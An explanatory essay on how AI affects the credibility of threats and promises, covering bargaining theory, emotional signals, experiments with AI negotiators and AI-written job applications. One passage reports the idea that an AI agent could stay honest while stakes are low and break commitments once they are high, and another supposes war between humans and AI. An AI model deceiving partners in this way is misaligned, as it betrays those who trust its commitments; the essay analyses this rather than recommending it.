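# Does Artificial Intelligence Make Threats and Promises Harder to Believe?

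## What makes a threat or a promise believable?

Bargaining depends on statements about the future. A union says that it will strike, a government that it will honour a treaty, a buyer that the last offer is final. Such a statement influences the other side only if it is credible. *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton, 2020), a research agenda on preventing destructive conflict between advanced AI systems, uses "credibility" to mean whether one party has reason to believe that another will do what it says it will do. Economists and political scientists developed the concept much earlier to study wage talks, price wars and nuclear deterrence.

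The definition concerns reasons for belief, so credibility differs from sincerity. A party can fully intend to carry out a threat but have no way to show it. AI agents, which are AI systems that take actions such as making offers with little step-by-step human direction, now face the same difficulty. Whether it is greater or smaller for them than for people depends on what makes a threat or promise credible.

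### A threat worked through

Suppose a threatener demands a prize from a target, and the prize is worth 1 to each of them. If the target refuses, the threatener can either carry out the threat, which lowers the target's payoff by 2 and the threatener's by 0.5, or do nothing, which leaves both payoffs unchanged.

| What happens | Threatener | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Target gives in | +1 | −1 |
| Target refuses, threatener carries out the threat | −0.5 | −2 |
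| Target refuses, threatener drops the threat | 0 | 0 |

If punishment were certain to follow a refusal, the target would comply, since losing 1 is better than losing 2. But once the target has refused, the threatener would lose 0.5 by punishing it and could not undo the refusal, so it does better to drop the threat. The target can work this out in advance, so it refuses and expects to lose nothing. The threatener gets nothing, even though it could inflict a loss twice as large as the one it demands.

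In game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, a set of plans is a Nash equilibrium when no player gains by changing only its own plan. A threatener's plan to punish any refusal and a target's plan to give in can meet this definition. The target does best to give in if it expects punishment, and the threatener loses nothing by planning a punishment that it never has to inflict. But if the target refused, the threatener would do better not to punish. A stricter test, subgame perfect equilibrium, requires each player's plan to remain its best one at every point in the game, including points that play never reaches. Clifton explains that, by this test, rational parties who meet only once never carry out threats of this kind, because nobody has reason to believe them.

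Suppose the threatener commits itself before making the demand. A commitment is a step that removes or penalizes the option of not doing what one has said. If the threatener can no longer drop the threat, the target will lose 1 by giving in and 2 by refusing, so it gives in. The threatener gets what it demanded without losing the 0.5 it would lose by carrying out the threat. A penalty of 0.6 for backing down would also work, because the threatener would then lose more by dropping the threat than by carrying it out.

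*An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling, 1956) points out that someone may threaten an act they have no incentive to carry out, either before the event or after. They still have an incentive to bind themselves to carrying it out, because the threat itself, rather than its fulfilment, gets them what they want. The economist Thomas Schelling built much of the theory of bargaining on this observation.

Belief also comes in degrees. Suppose the target thinks the threatener will follow through with probability *q*. The target then loses 2*q* on average by refusing and 1 by giving in, so the target gives in when *q* is above one half. If the threatened harm were 10 instead of 2, a *q* of just over one tenth would be enough. A larger threat can therefore work with a lower *q*, but Schelling pointed out that the size of a threat can itself make it hard to believe. His example was threatening atomic destruction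 for small misdemeanours. In these terms, AI's effect on a threat's credibility is its effect on *q*.

People do not always behave as the backward reasoning predicts. Clifton points to the Ultimatum Game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or refuses. If the responder refuses, both get nothing. A responder who cared only about money would accept any positive offer, but real people commonly refuse unfair ones, which amounts to carrying out the costly threat in the game above. Someone known to take offence can therefore make believable threats that a purely calculating person cannot, and visible anger makes this tendency easier for others to recognise.

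### The same trouble with promises

Promises fail for a similar reason. In the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, two parties each choose whether to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. The first number in each cell is the row player's payoff.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting yields 5 instead of 3 if the partner cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the partner defects. Each party therefore defects whatever it expects the other to do, and both end with 1 when they could have had 3.

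Suppose two players in a prisoner's dilemma talk first, and each promises to cooperate. These promises are cheap talk, statements that bind nobody and don't change the payoffs. A player who plans to defect has every reason to make the same promise as an honest one, so the listener learns nothing from it and defects.

A penalty of more than 2 for breaking the promise would change this. Defecting against a cooperator would then bring less than 3, and both could cooperate safely. Schelling illustrated the point with the "right to be sued", a legal privilege of corporations that looks like a burden once a suit arrives. Without this right, a company would have no way to make a promise that held, so nobody would lend it money or sign a contract with it.

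One binding promise can be enough if the parties move in turn. If the second mover binds itself to match the first mover's choice, the first mover gets 3 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so it cooperates. Schelling noted that if both have to move at the same time, both need to be able to make enforceable promises.

A successful threat never has to be carried out, but a successful promise has to be kept, often after the promisor has already received its side of the bargain. A commitment to carry out a threat is useless if the target can cancel it, so it is usually made to a third party, whereas a promise is made to the other side of the bargain, which can release the promisor. Even a sincere promise may be useless if the other side cannot observe what the promisor does. In Schelling's hardest case, a kidnapper would like to let the victim go and the victim would gladly swear silence, but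 they can find no way to make the oath binding.

More credibility is not always better. Binding oneself raises the joint payoff from 2 to 6 in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but in the threat game it only moves a prize worth 1 from the target to the threatener. One possible downside Clifton lists for his own field is that a better technical understanding of commitment might make extortionate threats more common and more effective.

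### Why rational parties fight

Failures of credibility can spoil a deal or, worse, lead to war. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist Fearon (1995) asked why rational leaders ever fight, given that war destroys things both sides want. The two sides could agree beforehand to whatever division a war would produce and keep what the fighting would have destroyed.

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein illustrates the argument with a numerical example, then applies it to a possible conflict between humanity and AI systems of comparable power. Two sides dispute a pot of resources. Each has an even chance of winning a war, the winner takes what is left, and the war destroys 20% of the pot. War is therefore worth 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 of the pot to each side. Every split between 40/60 and 60/40 gives both sides more than that. Political scientists call these splits the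 bargaining range.

In general, if one side wins with probability *p* and war destroys a fraction *d* of the stakes, that side will accept anything above *p*(1 − *d*) and its opponent anything above (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*). These minimum demands add up to 1 − *d*, so the range of deals both would accept has width *d*, the share that war would destroy. In Fearon's example, two parties are dividing $100, and war would cost each of them $20. War is worth $30 to each, so the range runs from about 30/70 to 70/30. This is wider than Goldstein's range because the fighting wastes $40 in all. The argument assumes that the parties do not enjoy gambling and that they can divide the stakes or make up the difference with payments or concessions elsewhere.

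Since such a range nearly always exists, a rational explanation of war must include a reason the parties don't settle within it. Fearon found two convincing reasons.

One reason two sides fight instead of settling is that each has private information and a motive to misrepresent it. Each side knows things about its own strength and resolve (how much loss it will accept before giving way) that the other does not. If both sides in Goldstein's example felt certain of victory, each would value war at 0.8 of the pot, and no split could satisfy both. They could correct such mistakes by telling each other what they know, but a side that looks stronger or more determined gets a better offer, so a weaker side has a motive to exaggerate. Fearon added to his model an opening announcement that one side could make at no loss to itself. Unless the other side picked its demands at random, it made the same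 demand whatever the announcement, and the risk of war did not change.

His historical case is July 1914. On 21 July the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate threatening language or military measures against Serbia. The warning was accurate but had little effect, because German leaders knew that Russia had a motive to talk this way whether or not it would fight. Three days earlier, the German foreign secretary had cabled that there was certain to be "some blustering in St. Petersburg".

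Fearon's other answer is the commitment problem, in which a deal that both sides prefer to conflict fails because at least one of them could not be trusted to keep it later. Two sides with complete information, who agree about the bargaining range and each other's strength, may still fight because one of them will have a reason to break the agreement, for instance because it expects to grow stronger.

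Fearon also considered stakes that nobody can divide, such as a throne, but thought they were a weaker explanation for war. Powell (2006) argued that this is really a commitment problem. Baliga and Sjöström (2024) explain the point in *Causes of War*, a survey of the formal literature. Two rivals could always toss a coin for the throne, but it is hard to bind the loser to accept the result.

*War Is in the Error Term*, a reply to Fearon, argues that his two conditions are necessary but not sufficient for war, and that whether a particular dispute ends in fighting is close to a matter of chance. That seems a fair limit on the theory, because a loss of credibility removes some ways of avoiding a fight, but the parties may still find another.

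Clifton's agenda uses "credibility" only for the commitment problem and treats private information separately. But the same threat, such as "We will fight if you take this," can be disbelieved for either reason. The listener may not know how much the speaker minds the losses from fighting, or may know and see that the speaker would rather back down. The threat game above is the second case, because both players know all the payoffs. If some threateners lost little by punishing, or even gained from it, and the target could not tell which kind it faced, the game would also involve private information.

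### Where credibility ordinarily comes from

People and states can make a threat or promise more believable in several ways, all of which change what a party stands to lose or what it can still do.

Reputation is the most familiar reason to believe a threat or a promise. A party that expects further dealings may carry out a threat at a loss of 0.5 because it would lose more in later disputes by giving up, and it may keep a promise for the same reason. This works only if others can see what the party said and what it did. Schelling added that parties without a history can build one by dividing a large bargain into small pieces. If two donors each pledge a million dollars to the Red Cross on condition that the other pays, they can pay in instalments, so that neither ever risks more than one instalment on the other's good faith.

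When the law enforces a commitment, a court imposes the penalty for breaking it. Legal enforcement helps promises much more than threats because, as Clifton remarks, the law does not usually let someone who makes a threat arrange to be jailed for failing to carry it out.

Costly signals are informative because a party without the claimed quality or intention would not find them worth sending. The cost may be sunk, meaning the party bears it immediately whatever happens later, as when a state builds weapons. Or the party may tie its hands, so that it suffers only if it backs down, as when a leader makes a public pledge that voters would punish him for breaking. Fearon warned that such signals can raise the danger of war, because the acts that best distinguish resolute parties from bluffers often carry a real risk of fighting.

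Finally, a party can remove its own options. Schelling's paradox is that the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself, as an army does when it burns the bridges behind it. His example is a buyer who would pay up to $20,000 for a house but wants it for $16,000. Saying "$16,000 is my limit" achieves little, but he could make an enforceable bet with a third party that he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would then cost him over $21,000, more than the house is worth to him, so a seller who sees the bet can only accept $16,000 or lose the sale. Sending an agent with instructions that nobody can change in time has the same effect.

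Such devices have weak points. The seller may find the third party and pay him a modest sum to cancel the bet. Someone who makes a commitment that the other side does not know about gives up flexibility and gains nothing. Worst of all, both sides may commit at once. Schelling imagined two people bargaining by letter, each bound by an offer from the moment of signing. If letters with incompatible offers cross in the mail, both people are bound and there is no sale. Baliga and Sjöström describe a formal version in which each side decides whether to attempt a commitment without knowing if the attempt will succeed. When attempts are easy enough to make, the model has a single equilibrium, in which war breaks out with positive probability. A technology that made commitment easy for everyone could therefore cause more bargains to fail in this way.

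### Clifton's question

Schelling found it remarkable that people and nations had no simple, universal way to commit themselves. Most of the available methods were ambiguous or only occasionally usable. Software might supply a better one, and much of Clifton's discussion takes that possibility seriously, since AI systems might be relatively transparent to one another, modify themselves, and build sophisticated commitment devices. But he also asked, "In what ways does artificial intelligence make credibility more difficult, rather than less so?" He gave one example, that machines lack evolved signals of intention such as credible signs of anger. He added that the credibility of an AI's stated commitments probably depends on how well others can interpret the system, but left the question open.

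What makes a threat or a promise believable may depend on whether an AI is dealing with another AI or with a human. Two AIs may each be able to inspect the other's program, an option that human negotiators have never had with each other. A human facing an AI can seldom do this and has to judge it by its conduct, using habits of judgement formed on other people. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, mention both pairings when they warn that difficulties in forming credible commitments, trust or reputation can prevent mutual gains.

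In a third pairing, human parties act through AI. Clifton notes that catastrophic failures of cooperation can also occur among human actors who use narrow but powerful AI tools. Here the AI acts on behalf of a principal, which may be a person or an organisation. The listener can doubt both whether the principal will stand by what the system says and whether the system will do what the principal intends. The older sources of credibility still partly apply to the principal, who may have a reputation to lose and assets that a court can seize, even where the software has neither.

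## Which human grounds for belief do machines lack?

People judge threats and promises partly by what they know about other people. An angry neighbour may well take revenge even if it hurts him too, and he will probably still live next door next year. An AI agent can write an equally angry message, but the reader cannot assume that revenge will follow or that the same agent will be there later.

### Anger and guilt as guarantees

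In the threat game above, the threatener lost 0.5 by punishing a refusal, so the target did not expect punishment. Suppose a refusal makes the threatener so angry that revenge is worth 0.6 to it. Punishing now leaves it 0.1 better off than dropping the threat, and a target who knows this will give in. Guilt can likewise support a promise, replacing the penalty that a court or a bet would otherwise have to supply. If breaking a promise would make a player in the Prisoner's Dilemma feel guilt equal to a loss of more than 2, that player does better to keep it when the other player cooperates.

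Hirshleifer (1987), in *On the Emotions as Guarantors of Threats and Promises*, and the economist Robert Frank, in *Passions Within Reason* (1988), proposed that human emotions make threats and promises believable. According to the summary of Frank's book in Collins (2012), *Robert Frank’s Passions Within Reason*, anger drives people to punish a cheat even when they lose by it, and guilt stops them from cheating when they would gain by it. Frank thought these feelings mattered most for people who care much more about today's gains than tomorrow's, since such people would often cheat if they acted on calculation alone. Someone known to have the feelings attracts trading partners and deters cheats, so a tendency to act at a loss could survive natural selection.

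The target has to know about the anger before deciding, so the emotion must show in the face or voice. The display must also be hard to fake, or bluffers would copy it until nobody believed it. And the emotion has to last until it is time to carry out the threat or keep the promise.

Collins doubts that faking is hard, because many psychopaths appear trustworthy. Frank's theory allows for some successful fakers. Cheats would prosper if everyone were honest, because nobody would bother to check. But if almost everyone cheated, the few honest people would take great trouble to find each other and would profit from doing so. Neither type therefore dies out, and emotional displays remain useful but unreliable evidence.

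Ross and Dumouchel, in *Emotions as strategic signals*, object to the game theory behind Frank's argument. They read Frank as relying on the philosopher David Gauthier's idea that a rational person can adopt a policy of keeping bargains with like-minded people even when breaking one would leave them better off, and they consider that idea discredited. Their objection weakens the narrower claim about credibility less, because if anger makes revenge worth 0.6, it changes the threatener's payoffs, and the target only needs to know what they are.

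### How well people read each other

The psychologist Lawrence Ian Reed and the political scientist Peter DeScioli tested whether angry faces make threats more believable. *The Emotional Moves of a Rational Actor* (Reed and DeScioli, 2017) describes the experiment, which first appeared in *The Commitment Function of Angry Facial Expressions*. In an Ultimatum Game over one dollar, the proposer read a demand from the responder and watched a short video of her face, either angry or neutral, before making an offer. When she demanded half the money, her expression made no difference to the average offer, because people often refuse less than half and the demand was believable anyway. When she demanded 70%, proposers offered more if she looked angry.

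However, the responder was an actress, and the experimenters had written her message. Her anger raised offers even though she produced it on request, which is a problem for a theory that depends on anger being hard to fake.

Reed and DeScioli also filmed pairs of people talking freely before a Prisoner's Dilemma and coded their facial movements. Players who smiled more were more likely to cooperate, both for felt smiles, which involve a muscle around the eye, and for contrived ones. But their partners were not clearly more likely to cooperate in return. They may have doubted the smiles, or believed them and seen a chance to exploit a cooperator. Some other experiments have found that smiles do make partners more likely to cooperate.

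Frank tested his claim with Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan in 1993. Strangers talked briefly, then predicted each other's choices in a Prisoner's Dilemma more accurately than chance. But in a 2006 meta-analysis of lie-detection experiments, Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo found that people's accuracy was close to chance. People may be able to learn from a conversation how willing someone generally is to cooperate, but not whether a particular statement is true.

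People also trust strangers on very little evidence. Schniter, an economist at Chapman University, notes that strangers often trust each other enough for a one-off exchange when they can easily communicate intentions and emotions. Even people known to have broken trust often regain it with promises and apologies. Humans therefore have a smaller advantage in reading each other than Frank's theory might suggest, and some of their trust rests on signals that a machine can copy.

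### Anger as a trained output

A language model can easily express anger in writing, or through a synthetic voice or face. But its tone comes from training, and an operator can change it with a sentence of instructions. An operator could tell a model to rage at every low offer and then accept anything above zero. Its messages might look exactly like those of a model that always refuses low offers, so the other side couldn't tell from the anger alone whether the model would refuse one.

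It is harder to tell whether the display predicts later action. In Frank's account, the feeling that produces the scowl also produces the revenge, and the person cannot easily switch it off. A language model also uses one network to write the angry sentence and to choose whether to refuse, so the sentence might predict the refusal. An outsider would need evidence of that link, either from the model's past conduct or from its internal workings. That evidence could become useless once the operator changed the model or its instructions.

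Losing these cues matters most when an AI deals with a human, because humans are used to relying on them. Two AI agents can give little weight to each other's angry words and look for evidence elsewhere.

### Who refuses a bad offer?

A machine without anger might still turn down bad offers, even when accepting would leave it better off, because language models learn from human writing and may pick up human habits of fairness and spite from it. Fu, Hanaki and Wang (2026), in *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?*, report an experiment relevant to this and to how people treat such a machine. In March 2026 they brought 78 people, mostly students, into a laboratory at the University of Osaka. One group of 26 bargained with each other, and another 26 bargained with OpenAI's GPT-5.4. The remaining 26 also faced GPT-5.4, but a coin toss decided whether each of them was paid for their own points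 or for points that an AI agent had earned against someone else. The AI's points could therefore earn money for another participant.

Each participant played ten rounds, with roles assigned at random. In each round, two players bargained over how to divide 100 points. Player 1 made an offer. If Player 2 refused it, Player 2 made a counteroffer, and if Player 1 refused that, Player 1 made a final offer. If Player 2 refused the final offer, both got nothing. With each new stage, Player 1's points kept only 60% of their value and Player 2's only 40%.

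If both players care only about money, backward reasoning predicts a lopsided split. Player 1 could claim all 100 points at the last stage, which would be worth 36 after two delays. Player 2's counteroffer must therefore give Player 1 60 points, because 60 × 0.6 = 36. That leaves Player 2 with 40 points, worth 40 × 0.4 = 16. So Player 1 can open by offering 16, and Player 2 should accept.

Almost nobody offered so little. In the table, an unfair offer is one that gives the responder fewer than 50 points.

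| | Human with human | Human with AI | Human with AI whose earnings could go to a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average opening offer by a human | 41.7 | 38.2 | 38.3 |
| Even splits among 130 human opening offers | 27 | 9 | 11 |
| Unfair opening offers accepted by human responders | 85.3% | 86.0% | 97.6% |
| Bargains that left both sides with nothing | 8.5% | 1.9% | 0% |

In the human pairs, responders turned down 15 unfair opening offers, and in 11 of these cases they then asked for a share worth less to them than the offer they had refused. Human responders facing the AI did this after all 18 of their refusals. Such behaviour gives people a reason to believe one another's threats to walk away. *Credible Threats* (2025) proposes that communicating a threat can itself change beliefs and emotions, with large effects in settings where standard analysis predicts none.

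GPT-5.4 in the plain AI group also turned down 17% of unfair opening offers and, by the same measure, lost points each time. In separate runs, Fu and colleagues found that the model accepted an offer of 24 points in 30% of trials, 30 points in 62% and 38 points in 98%. After a refusal, it usually asked to keep 40 points, which were worth 16 after the delay, so refusing 30 meant giving up 14.

This looks like human spite, but its cause is unclear. When the researchers asked GPT-5.4 to explain its opening offers, the explanations were mainly about delay and the advantage of moving first, and rarely mentioned fairness. The refusals could come from patterns in human writing or from mistakes about the value of waiting. Either way, someone who knew these figures would have good reason to expect an offer of 24 to fail.

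The AI refused unfair offers about as often as people did, but participants still offered it less than they offered each other. They may have expected it to accept worse offers, or felt less generous towards a machine. The experiment cannot separate these explanations, but participants who faced the AI were marginally more likely to say they had probed for the lowest offer it would accept.

People also reported less anger and disappointment when bargaining with the AI. Over all ten rounds, they refused unfair offers from the AI and from humans at similar rates, but in the last five they refused the human offers more often, perhaps because an AI's low offer seemed less deliberate. Fu and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Borthakur and others that found the opposite. People in that repeated ultimatum game rejected disadvantageous offers from AI more often than similar offers from humans.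 So it is unclear whether a human's threat to refuse is weaker against a machine.

The payment rule had a clearer effect. When the AI's earnings could go to a person, refusals of unfair offers fell from 14% to 2.4%, even though participants had less to lose by refusing, since their own points counted only half the time under this rule. The most likely explanation is that they did not want to take money from another participant. If the result holds outside the laboratory, a person who bargains through an AI may get low offers accepted more easily by making clear that a human will receive the money.

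These results come from a small sample, one set of delay costs and one model, and other models have behaved differently. Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, had 216 people trade coloured chips, then repeated the games with two models from 2024, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. People's proposals fitted norms of fairness and were refused more often. GPT-4o made cautious, generous proposals, which other copies of the model usually accepted. A model trained on human text evidently need not be as stubborn as people are.

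### Reputation without a fixed identity

A party's past behaviour can make it believable even when nobody can read its face. Reputation works if the party lasts, has something to lose and leaves a record that others can check. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, cheating a cooperator brings 5 instead of 3, a gain of 2. Suppose that a cheat expects five later deals, each worth 3 to a party with a clean record and 1 to a party known to have cheated. Exposure would therefore lose it 10. If later partners connect the breach to it with probability *r*, the expected loss is 10*r*, so cheating leaves it better off if *r* is below one fifth.

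Several features of AI agents can lower *r*. One copy of a model can make a promise, and another copy with no memory of it can handle the next stage of the deal. In the Osaka experiment, GPT-5.4 had access to earlier stages of the same round but not to previous rounds, so its behaviour could not depend on how anyone had treated it in those rounds. An operator whose agent has a bad reputation can also open a new account, unless a technical system links it to the old one.

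Even an accurate record of a model's behavior can go out of date, because a provider may replace the model and keep the product's name. Affonso's 2026 comparison of 25 models, which Fu and colleagues cite, found that cooperation varies across providers and generations. A model's behavior can also change with its instructions. Of GPT-5.4's 260 opening offers to people, 253 were 40. When the researchers ran the same prompt with an added request to explain the choice, the model offered 40 in only 194 of 260 runs and 16 in another 26. A partner who had learned to expect 40 would have been wrong in about a quarter of those runs.

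An AI agent also has less to lose than a person does. It may own nothing, and shutting down one copy leaves the others running. People can also escape a bad record, for example by dissolving a company and founding another, but this usually takes more time and money than opening a new account for an agent. But if the agent acts for a known person or firm, that person or firm still has a reputation to protect.

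Having many copies can also strengthen a model's reputation. If all copies behave alike, each deal is evidence about every other deal. If observers check 1,000 independent deals by one version of a model and find no broken promises, they can be about 95% confident, by a standard statistical rule, that it breaks fewer than 3 promises in 1,000. Few human negotiators have such a long record. The provider also has more at stake, since one copy's breach could cost it business everywhere. All this depends on the next deal resembling the earlier ones in model version, instructions and stakes.

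Stakes are the hardest of these to match. In *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios*, an analysis of how advanced AI systems could commit themselves to one another, Leskelä (2020) points out that an agent with long-term goals would be honest while the stakes were low, whatever it planned to do once they were high. A contest in which one side might eliminate the others makes this worse, because the winner would have few future partners to worry about. A reader of Leskelä's post replied that the problem partly corrects itself, because if honesty in small matters proved little, fewer agents would use it to win trust, and such honesty would become better evidence again.

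The same reader noted that people find it psychologically hard to switch between honesty and lying, so their conduct in small matters is linked to their conduct in large ones. Among very different minds, even systematic lying about trifles could become an accepted sign of honesty about important things. A long record of small kept promises may therefore be weaker evidence about an unfamiliar AI than about a person.

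### Shared origins and common expectations

Humans share an evolutionary history that adapted them to social coordination. AI systems developed by different methods may have no comparable shared background. Leskelä suggests that humans could therefore be better at credibility and honesty than AI systems are with each other, even if the AI systems are far more capable overall. She credits the point to AI researcher Richard Ngo.

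Some AI systems will have more in common than others. In Leskelä's example, agents A and B trust each other because they share many components, and B and C trust each other because they share a history. A and C have no direct reason to trust each other, but they can verify an agreement through B. Today's language models also learn from much of the same human writing, so they have more in common than Leskelä's independently trained systems would. Even so, Affonso found differences in how they cooperate.

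Goldstein raises a related problem. If AI and humans went to war, both might prefer to limit it, for instance by sparing cities. In his example, each side gets 0.4 if both limit the war and 0.1 if both wage total war. If only one side limits it, that side gets 0 and the other gets 0.3. A side that expects restraint therefore does best to show restraint too. If it thinks the chance of restraint is below one half, it does better to wage total war. A promise of restraint is easier to keep here than in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but each side still has to believe that the other will keep it.

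People often find such an expectation through a focal point, an option that stands out to everyone without discussion. When Schelling's players each had to name the same positive number to win a prize, they tended to choose 1. In war, a coastline or the line between nuclear and conventional weapons can become a limit in the same way. Goldstein argues that many of these limits work because they apply to both sides. A state spares enemy civilians partly so that the enemy will spare its own. AI systems might have no civilians or cities, and a biological weapon might not harm them.

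The same difficulty affects tit for tat, the strategy of treating others as they have treated you. This strategy helps sustain cooperation in repeated dealings, but it requires each side to recognise an equivalent response. Goldstein mentions a possible remedy, adapted from the physicist Leo Szilard, which is to publish a list matching each human city to a cluster of AI computers. Each side would then know in advance what it stood to lose by attacking.

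A language model trained on human writing would know about coastlines, the nuclear taboo and the number 1, which could help it guess where a human opponent expected a war to stop. But an AI would still have no city of its own to protect, and fear of losing one is part of what makes a human promise to spare cities believable.

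## Does AI make costly signals worthless?

A party that others cannot judge by its face or its history can still send a costly signal. The scowl of Reed and DeScioli's actress was not a costly signal, but a careful letter or a detailed plan used to be one because it took time and skill to write. With a language model, writing one now takes much less of both.

### Spence's model

In *Job Market Signaling* (1973), the economist Michael Spence explained how a signal can reveal ability that nobody sees directly. His main example was education, but a job application works the same way. Suppose employers pay 2 extra to a worker they believe to be able. A good application takes time and trouble worth 1 to an able worker and 3 to a less able worker.

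| | Able worker | Less able worker |
|---|---|---|
| Extra pay for a good application | 2 | 2 |
| Cost without AI | 1 | 3 |
| **Gain without AI** | **+1** | **−1** |
| Cost with AI | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| **Gain with AI, at the same pay** | **+1.8** | **+1.8** |

Without AI, only able workers apply well, so employers are right to pay extra for a good application. With AI, everyone applies well, so employers learn nothing from a good application and the extra pay has to fall. If half the workers are able, a good application is worth only 1 extra on average, and once the extra pay falls to that level, each worker gains 0.8 by applying well. Able workers used to gain 1 and less able workers nothing, so AI has hurt able workers and helped less able ones.

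A signal sorts people when the reward is more than the signal costs those who have the quality and less than it costs those who lack it. Lowering these costs does harm only if it closes the gap between them. Costs of 0.2 and 2.2 would sort these workers as well as costs of 1 and 3, and would waste less of the able workers' time.

### Job applications before and after ChatGPT

A freelancer's application is partly a promise to do the job well, usually made to an employer who has never worked with her. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) tested whether language models had made such promises harder to believe. They studied about 61,000 fixed-price coding jobs and 2.7 million applications on Freelancer.com, a large online market for short jobs, from January 2021 to July 2024. Applicants name a price and write a short proposal. The platform lists them mainly by reputation, and the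 employer chooses one or none.

Galdin and Silbert measured effort as the time between a worker's first click on the job post and the submission of the proposal. Before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, that time averaged about a minute and a half. To measure the signal, they had a language model grade proposals on nine questions, such as whether the writer had read the post and understood the task. Scores ran from 0 to 18. Tailoring to the job counted double, but a near-copy of the worker's other proposals got no credit for it. On a small sample, the model's grades differed from a human reader's no more than two human readers' grades differed from each other.

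The platform introduced its own AI writing tool in April 2023. Click records show which proposals came from it but not who pasted in text from ChatGPT, so the other proposals from this period probably include some AI writing too.

| | Before ChatGPT | After March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Average score of a proposal | 5.2 | 7.5 overall, 11.9 with the platform's tool |
| Price cut that raises the chance of hiring as much as a one-standard-deviation better score | $25.67 | $14.85 |
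| Does more time go with a higher score? | Yes | Yes without the platform's tool, but the reverse with it |
| Does the score predict a completed job with a five-star rating? | Yes | No |

Before ChatGPT, a given worker's proposals scored higher when she spent longer on them, and workers who had spent longer were more likely to finish the job with five stars. Employers could not see the time spent, but they could roughly estimate it from the proposal. After ChatGPT, time spent still predicted a good result, but employers could no longer reliably infer it from the proposal. Proposal scores varied more than before, but the differences no longer helped employers identify who would do the work well.

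The later figures on completed jobs cover only 1,659 hired workers, compared with 8,185 earlier, but the new estimate is precise enough to rule out a link as strong as the old one. Employers still paid something for a high score, perhaps because they had not fully adjusted.

Galdin and Silbert built a version of Spence's model to find out how this affects who gets the work, and fitted it to data from before ChatGPT. In the model, able workers find it easier to put effort into a proposal, and employers weigh price, reputation and the ability they infer from the proposal. Galdin and Silbert estimated each worker's ability and her cost of doing the job from her price and effort, then simulated the same market without written signals.

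In the simulation, employers hired workers from the top fifth of ability 19% less often and workers from the bottom fifth 14% more often. Without a way to show ability, workers had to compete on price, and able workers tended to need higher pay. The hiring rate fell most, by 24%, for the able workers with the highest costs. Average wages fell by 5%. Workers' total gains from the market, after their costs, fell by 4%, while employers' gains rose by less than 1%, because lower wages made up for the weaker hires. Combined gains fell by 1%.

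These estimates assume that written signals disappear completely while everything else stays fixed, and the real market had not gone that far. Hired workers still completed jobs at 99% of the earlier rate. The model also uses effort on proposals to measure ability, so it leaves out any skill that this effort did not reflect. The evidence that the signal weakened is therefore stronger than the evidence for what would happen if it disappeared.

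Galdin and Silbert suggest that AI could help in less crowded job markets. The average job in their sample drew 29 applications before ChatGPT and 63 afterwards, so workers had a strong incentive to look as impressive as possible. Where work is easier to find, a worker might use a language model to explain which jobs suit her, and an honest description would help both her and the employer. Galdin and Silbert offer this as a conjecture in their conclusion and did not test it with their economic model.

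### Cover letters and the signals that replace them

Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied the launch of the same writing tool, which was available only to workers on certain paid plans. They compared workers with and without access, using more than 5 million cover letters for programming and marketing jobs. They measured tailoring by how closely a letter's distinctive words matched those of the job post. Using the tool raised tailoring by 1.3 standard deviations, and workers who had previously written less tailored letters gained the most, which narrowed the gap between workers that signaling depends on in Spence's model.

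After the launch, the correlation between tailoring and callbacks (private messages from employers) fell by 52%. The fall began within a month and was larger among employers who had hired recently. Workers who wrote their letters without the tool also got less credit for their effort, because employers could not tell their letters from the automatic ones.

Employers turned to workers' records instead. The correlation between callbacks and the platform's reputation score rose by 22%. A history of finished jobs is harder to fake than a letter, but it may be a poor replacement. Galdin and Silbert estimated that reputation and other visible characteristics explain only about 3% of the variation in ability. Relying on records also puts newcomers at a disadvantage, because they have none.

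Editing may be another replacement signal. Most workers sent the tool's drafts almost unchanged. When a worker spent one standard deviation longer editing, the chance of a job offer was 0.29 percentage points higher, a difference equal to about two thirds of the average offer rate for AI-assisted letters. This does not prove that editing caused the offers, because workers may edit more when a job suits them.

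Some evidence suggests that the harm is limited. Cui and colleagues found no change in total hiring, job completion or wages after the launch, although they call this result preliminary. They also cite work by Emma Wiles, Zanele Munyikwa and John Horton in which older, non-generative writing software helped jobseekers find work without making employers less satisfied. Clearer writing can help an employer understand an applicant even if it isn't a sign of effort. But Cui and colleagues also cite a 2026 experiment by Bo Cowgill and others which found that generative AI can make screening less accurate. Total hiring can also stay steady while the mix of people hired changes. In Galdin and Silbert's simulation, the share of jobs filled fell by only 1.5%, but the most able workers' chances of being hired fell by nearly a fifth.

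### When the standard rises

Employers can respond to better applications by asking for more. Suppose AI cuts the cost of each unit of quality to 0.2 for an able worker and 0.3 for a less able one, and the reward is still 2. Both would gain by producing one unit. But if employers reserve the reward for seven units, the less able worker would have to spend 2.1, which is more than the reward, and so doesn't try. The able worker spends 1.4 and still gains. The signal again distinguishes the two workers, but it costs the able worker more than the 1 it did without AI.

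In *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling*, Vaccari (2026) derives this result in a model with two levels of ability. Even when applications still reveal ability perfectly, the extra work can outweigh everything AI saves. If standing out isn't worth the effort, able workers may stop trying and send the same application as everyone else. The company that sells the AI may not want to prevent this contest, because it can raise the standard by improving its help for weaker applicants, and stronger applicants then buy more help to meet it.

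*AI and the Market for Signals* (Cetemen and Ozdenoren, 2026) adds that early work also builds skill. In its model, less able workers buy AI output and submit it as their own, which raises how much the most able must produce. Unless AI is very cheap, the most able then work harder than they did before AI, while the buyers work less and learn less. In education, where an essay's only value is as evidence about the student, nobody gains from AI as long as employers can still tell abilities apart, and many students lose.

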